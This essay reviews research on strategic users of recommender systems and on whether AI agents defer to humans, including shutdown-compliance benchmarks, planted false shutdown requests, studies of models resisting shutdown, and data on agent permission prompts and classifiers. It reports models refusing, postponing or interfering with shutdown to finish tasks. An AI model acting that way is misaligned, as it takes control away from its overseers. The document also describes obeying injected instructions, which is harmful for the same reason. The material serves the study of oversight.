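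People who believed the algorithm tracked likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who believed it tracked listening time. People who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more ratings than those who didn't, skipped 3 more songs within the first five seconds, and listened to each song for roughly 18% less time. Cen and colleagues interpret this as people hurrying through songs to give the algorithm more information, at the expense of enjoying the music.

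Some predicted effects didn't appear. Information about the algorithm had no significant effect on average listening time or quick skips, and its effect on how much listening time varied between songs was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The information also didn't matter more to people who expected recommendations than to people who didn't. This fits poorly with the claim that users steer recommenders, because people who expect no recommendations have nothing to gain by adapting to the algorithm. Cen and colleagues suggest that people may bring habits from platforms such as Spotify.

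Participants might also have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that people told about listening time gave fewer ratings than people told nothing, though neither group was told about ratings. The comparison between people who did and didn't expect recommendations is more convincing, because each participant saw only one description of the study and couldn't easily guess the other.

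In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described changing their behaviour on real platforms to influence what they would see. One gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated in order to hear similar bands. Others used private browsing or kept several accounts. The 47% is rough because Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, and its estimates had a standard deviation of 19 points.

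*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) had predicted that users would mostly pick what they like best at the moment, since working out how a recommender will respond takes effort and people rarely consider the whole system. The music experiment is evidence against the claim that users mostly choose this way, but it provides little evidence against the claim that they rarely consider the whole system. Participants acted on simple beliefs about the algorithm, and Cen and colleagues leave open whether this gets them better recommendations. They also note that real platforms seldom explain how they learn, so users there have to guess.

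### What a strategic click does to the data

Recommenders learn from clicks by assuming that a click shows what the user thinks of the item. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) models a user for whom this is false. She gains 1 from each click on a video she likes and loses 1 from each click on one she dislikes. A naive user clicks on everything she likes, while a strategic user skips a few comedies she would enjoy because they are unlike the rest of her tastes and would lead the platform to misjudge her. In this example, both she and the platform do better when she is strategic.

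As an example with invented numbers, suppose a user likes 80% of documentaries and 20% of comedies, and the platform first shows her a comedy she likes. If she clicks it, the platform fills the next ten places with five documentaries and five comedies. If she skips it, she gets ten documentaries. Clicking gives her 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 videos she enjoys, and skipping gives her 8. She therefore skips, and the platform gets 8 clicks instead of 6.

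But the platform's data now show that she rejected a comedy she likes. That does no harm while the platform keeps the same rule. If it changes to one that ignores single clicks, she no longer has a reason to hold back and will click on comedies that the old data suggested she would skip. The proposals to train a recommender on predicted clicks, or on what would happen if its posts did not change users' opinions, need accurate predictions of how users respond. Those predictions will be wrong in the same way if the data come from users who were steering an older system.

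Strategic behaviour can also mislead a company that compares two algorithms. Cen and colleagues point out that a new algorithm might get more likes because people enjoy its suggestions, or because they dislike them and are trying to push it towards something else. The company would see the same increase in both cases.

Steering may burden some users more than others. Cen and colleagues describe a 2023 model by Haupt, Podimata and Hadfield-Menell in which strategic users exaggerate how they differ from people with other tastes, which affects minorities in particular. For example, someone with unusual tastes might avoid popular songs she likes so that the system doesn't group her with the majority.

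Users also give up something each time they steer. Araldo, Mayer and colleagues (2026) study this in *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies*, using a model of subsidies. A government pays people to choose public transport and adjusts the payment to what it believes each person prefers, so a traveller might pose as a committed driver to get a larger payment. In earlier models she could simply report a false profile, but here the government infers her profile from her trips, so she has to drive on days when she would rather take the train. Araldo and colleagues prove an upper limit on her gain, which is lower when profiles are harder to tell apart.

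The same applies to the comedy example. The user gains 3 if the platform classifies her as disliking comedies (8 instead of 5 over the next ten places), and she loses 1 for each comedy she skips. If the platform changed her feed only after four skips, she would do better to click on what she likes. A recommender that learns slowly is therefore harder to steer and gets more clicks that reflect users' real tastes, but it is also slower to detect when those tastes change.

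Users can also influence each other's feeds, since many recommenders predict what one person will like from the behaviour of similar people. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, and 32 said that they had interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what others would see. For two common types of recommender, Sharma and colleagues measure "reachability", a user's power to get a chosen item recommended to her, and "stability", the resistance of her recommendations to other people's ratings. A standard system based on matrix factorisation, which predicts ratings from patterns shared across users and items, gave people more power over their own feeds than a recurrent neural network did, but also left their feeds more exposed to other users.

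## Do current AI systems defer to human instructions?

All three explanations of deference predict that an AI system will usually stop when a person tells it to, so a high rate of stopping doesn't favour any of them. They differ on when it won't stop. In the off-switch game, an AI defers because it is unsure what the human wants, so it should defer less when it is confident in its own judgement or doubts the human's. Researchers who want obedience built in expect reliable deference only from systems trained for it, so models with different training should behave differently in the same situation. If deference depends on who knows what, exceptions should occur when the AI knows something relevant that the human doesn't.

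### Telling an agent to stop

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested the human-first order on language models from seven companies. The researchers took records of AI agents at work, cut each off partway, inserted a shutdown request, and asked a model to continue from there. Of the 150 tasks, 100 come from two standard benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) and Terminal-Bench 2 (jobs at a command line). The other 50 are sessions with real developers from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which collected them from public software projects. Each task has six wordings of the request and ten points of interruption, for a total of 63,000 tests across all the models.

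A model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first ask the test software to check the request's digital signature to confirm it came from the operator. Postponing, refusing or proposing more work counted as non-compliance. The overall non-compliance rate was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on the developer sessions. The highest rate for any model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench.

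The developer sessions are the best evidence that training matters. Every model continued from the same records and was interrupted at the same points by the same requests, so differences in what the models knew about the task are unlikely to explain the differences in compliance. Qwen failed to comply 6.1% of the time, and Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro just under 2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6-Sol, Grok 4.6 and Fable 5 never refused, postponed or carried on.

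Compliance seems to vary between models from the same developer, though. In a smaller test with a single plain request to stop and no signature, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 failed to comply in 44% of 50 tasks, while its Opus 5 and Fable 5 complied in all of them.

Models may also behave well because they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The average was about 95% for SWE-bench, 98% for Terminal-Bench and 79% for the developer sessions, close to the 81% for transcripts of genuine use. Test recognition is therefore least likely to explain good behaviour in the developer sessions, where four of the seven models had no violations.

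### Judging who sent the message

Models complied less when the request arrived as plain text, with no way to check who had sent it. Biyani and colleagues report a non-compliance rate of 47.5% for Qwen on Terminal-Bench in these runs. Part of the difference comes from the scoring. Without the check, a reply that chose none of the options always counted as non-compliance, but in runs with the check, an empty or garbled reply counted as "no decision". The first two columns of the table avoid this problem by giving the share of Terminal-Bench replies that didn't register a stop.

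The last column comes from a separate test in which the researchers planted a false shutdown request in files the agent was reading, so stopping was the wrong response.

| Model | Didn't stop, check available | Didn't stop, no check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
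| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The check helped every model except DeepSeek, which registered no decision in a fifth of its replies when the check was available. Gemini stopped for nearly every genuine request but also for most of the false ones, so its high rate of stopping is weaker evidence of deference to people than it looks. It may stop for almost any text of this kind.

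The human-first diagrams assume that the AI sees the human's decision exactly. A real agent sees a piece of text and has to judge whether someone with authority wrote it. In the off-switch example, the action is worth +5 with probability 0.6 and -5 otherwise. A genuine stop request from a faultless human means the action is worth -5, while a forged one carries no information, so the action is still worth 1 on average. An AI that can't check whether the request is genuine should ignore it only if it puts the chance of forgery above 5/6. If checking doesn't reduce its payoff, the AI does better by checking, because it can then stop for genuine requests and carry on after forged ones.

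On Terminal-Bench, 38.6% of the non-compliant replies called the request suspicious. Most of these replies came from Qwen, and the model had rarely used the free check before giving them. The robot in the off-switch game wants the human's verdict because it is uncertain, so an AI that doubts a message but carries on without checking isn't behaving like that robot. Its behavior looks more like a learned reaction to text that resembles an attack.

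### Reasons and timing

The wording of the request changed the results a great deal. The rates below pool all seven models in the runs without a signature.

| Request | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has used 95% of its budget and must stop | 20.6% | 31.1% |
| "Stop now, please", with no reason | 6.0% | 23.7% |
| Scheduled shutdown | 6.3% | 22.5% |
| Emergency elsewhere needs the resources | 2.9% | 18.3% |
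| The task is cancelled and nobody will use the changes | 3.1% | 5.1% |
| A human overseer has requested an emergency halt | 0.9% | 3.1% |

An AI that weighs instructions should care about the reasons behind them. The cancellation notice removes the value of finishing, so an agent has no reason to act on the knowledge that its work is nearly done. With the signature check, cancellation produced the least non-compliance in all three sets of tasks, which fits both the off-switch game and the information view. The budget warning has the opposite effect on some models, which treat it as a deadline. Kimi wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

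The overseer's emergency halt gets the most compliance in these runs even though it contains nothing about the task, which fits the obedience view better. But the word "emergency" also gives the model information, by suggesting that carrying on could be dangerous. The six requests differ in several ways at once, so the comparison can't show whether models respond to the human's authority or to the implied danger.

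Timing should matter if agents defer because they are uncertain, since an agent usually knows more about its task later on. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the record to 1.2% in the last. On Terminal-Bench, it peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end, as fewer replies called the request suspicious, put the task first or claimed to be nearly finished. It hardly changed on the developer sessions. In the runs without a signature, non-compliance was higher in the last tenth than in the first on both SWE-bench (10.0% against 2.3%) and Terminal-Bench (22.9% against 14.8%). The late rise is consistent with agents growing more confident, but also with training that rewarded them for finishing tasks, and it appears only on SWE-bench when the signature check is in place.

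### Conflicting instructions or self-protection?

ShutdownMod measures obedience once a request has arrived. The model can't influence whether the request comes, so an agent that would talk its operator out of sending one could still get a perfect score. In Carey and Everitt's terms, the test covers obedience but not the human's vigilance. An earlier paper, *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), comes closer to testing what the AI does before the human acts. Biyani and colleagues cite it as showing that some models interfere with a shutdown mechanism so that they can finish a task.

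This looks like the behaviour that the shutdown problem predicts, but the model may be resolving conflicting instructions badly, without valuing its own survival. It has been told to finish a task and to allow a shutdown, but not which comes first.

Another team tested this explanation on Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model. The model worked through maths problems and learned partway that requesting the next one would shut down its machine. It requested the next problem at once in only 7% of 1,000 runs. With instructions that a shutdown might come and that it should allow this, the figure rose to 84%. With the further instruction that allowing shutdown took priority over everything else, it rose to 100%, and it stayed there when the model also learned that a newer model would replace it. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs under the clarified instructions. All three models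 also complied every time if the shutdown came after the task was finished. The scoring counted even harmless moves, such as handing in answers early, as failures.

These results are good evidence that the original behaviour came mostly from the conflict between instructions, since a strong drive to survive should have produced some resistance when the model faced replacement or had nothing left to do. But a model that resists shutdown to finish its work still does so for the reason that worried Soares and colleagues: a system can achieve most goals more easily if it keeps running. The clarified instructions fixed one conflict that the researchers already knew about. Similar wording didn't remove the behaviour completely in every experiment, and developers can't list every conflict in advance.

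ShutdownMod gives this explanation some support. Of the non-compliant replies whose reasons Biyani and colleagues could classify, 12% to 26%, depending on the set of tasks, put the task ahead of the request. On the developer sessions, another 18.5% agreed to stop but chose the command DEFER, which postponed the shutdown. "Defer" can also mean "yield", so some of these models may have meant to comply.

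In the developer sessions, 60.8% of the non-compliant replies came after the software had confirmed the signature, which removed doubt about the sender. Confusion about priorities could still explain these replies, because the protocol listed postponing and refusing among the permitted responses and didn't tell the model that a shutdown request outranked its task. Running the same tests with that rule stated would show how much non-compliance remains.

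Replies in which the model said its work was nearly finished do fit the information view. Kimi, for example, confirmed a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". The operator might not have known this, and might have waited a moment if told. Such replies were a small part of the non-compliance, at 14.4% on SWE-bench, 8.0% on the developer sessions and 5.4% on Terminal-Bench.

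### When agents stop to ask

In the AI-first order, deference means that the agent proposes and waits. The most detailed figures are in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. As tasks got harder, its own stops increased faster than interruptions by users. Cosmic, a software company that wrote about the study, reports that on the most complex tasks Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%. A turn is one user prompt and everything the agent does in response.

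Anthropic also had Claude classify its reasons for stopping, so the percentages are approximate. About 48% of stops were to settle what the user wanted, either by choosing between approaches (35%) or by clarifying a vague request (13%). Another 33% were to get something from the user, either test results and diagnostic information (21%) or passwords and access (12%). Only 11% were to get approval before acting, which is the move in the off-switch game.

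The rise in questions as tasks get harder could come from uncertainty about human wishes or from training, since Anthropic says that it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. These data can't show which, and finding out would require comparing Claude with an equally capable agent that had no such training. The data also don't test the information view, because they don't record how much the user knew about each question.

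Independent data suggest that AI agents ask for clarification less often than their behavior on the most complex tasks would imply. Baumann and colleagues studied almost 18,000 coding sessions, about 69% of them with Claude Code, and found that agents rarely stop to ask. The longest 0.1% of turns last almost an hour. The developers had all chosen to publish their logs, so they may not be typical users.

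### What people do with the question

The software, not the model, triggers many of the pauses in Claude Code. In manual mode, it shows a permission prompt before the agent runs certain commands, however sure the model is. The approval figures are therefore evidence about the human in the off-switch game, not about the AI.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of Claude's plans. Most commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. To test for carelessness, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers, who didn't know what the study was measuring, caught 13.6% of these commands. Their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.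 They weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful than real users.

Freedman and Gleave suggest that a robot should ask only about small, simple steps because people can judge those accurately. But in the experiment people judged single commands badly, and users push back far more on whole plans than on single commands. The higher rejection rate suggests that users read the plans, though it doesn't prove that they judge them well.

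We can apply the 13.6% figure to the off-switch game. When the robot was 99% sure that the action was good, asking a faultless human added 0.05 to the expected payoff. Asking a human who catches 13.6% of the bad actions and never blocks a good one adds only about 0.007, so even a tiny penalty for asking outweighs it. An AI that shared the human's payoff would therefore stop asking about routine commands, even though it still cared what the human wanted.

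Users start 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions with permission prompts switched off, according to Anthropic. In August 2026 the company began making "auto mode" the default on most individual and team plans. In this mode, an automated classifier reviews each action. When it blocks one, Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to manual approvals. The classifier caught 89% of the dangerous commands in an experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Anthropic was using these figures to justify a change to its own product. The programmer Simon Willison points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still get through, but he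 accepts that constant approvals don't make people safe.

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. This removes most of the human's chances to move last by answering a question. Users still rely on two other ways of moving last.

One way people can oversee an AI system is to interrupt it. In Anthropic's data on autonomy, people with fewer than 50 sessions approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this exceeds 40%. Over the same range, interruptions rise from 5% of turns to about 9%. Baumann and colleagues found interruptions in 4.5% of turns. Overman and Bayati's Oversight Game doesn't allow such interruptions, because its human can intervene only when the AI asks. That assumption is too pessimistic for supervised coding.

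People can also correct the work afterwards. In the sessions Baumann and colleagues collected, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns by correcting the work, rejecting it or reporting a failure. Each complaint is also the next instruction, so the same exchange is AI-first for the work just done and human-first for the work that follows. Correcting work afterwards is enough only if the damage can be undone. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API are irreversible, but the estimate was made by Claude, and the company can't see everything its customers build.

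Human oversight also requires someone to check the work. In a sample of 230 agent-written code changes that software projects accepted in May and June 2026, Amplifying's *Coding Agents* found that 44.3% had no human reviewer on GitHub, where the projects keep their code. The people who set the agents to work may have read some of these changes before submitting them.
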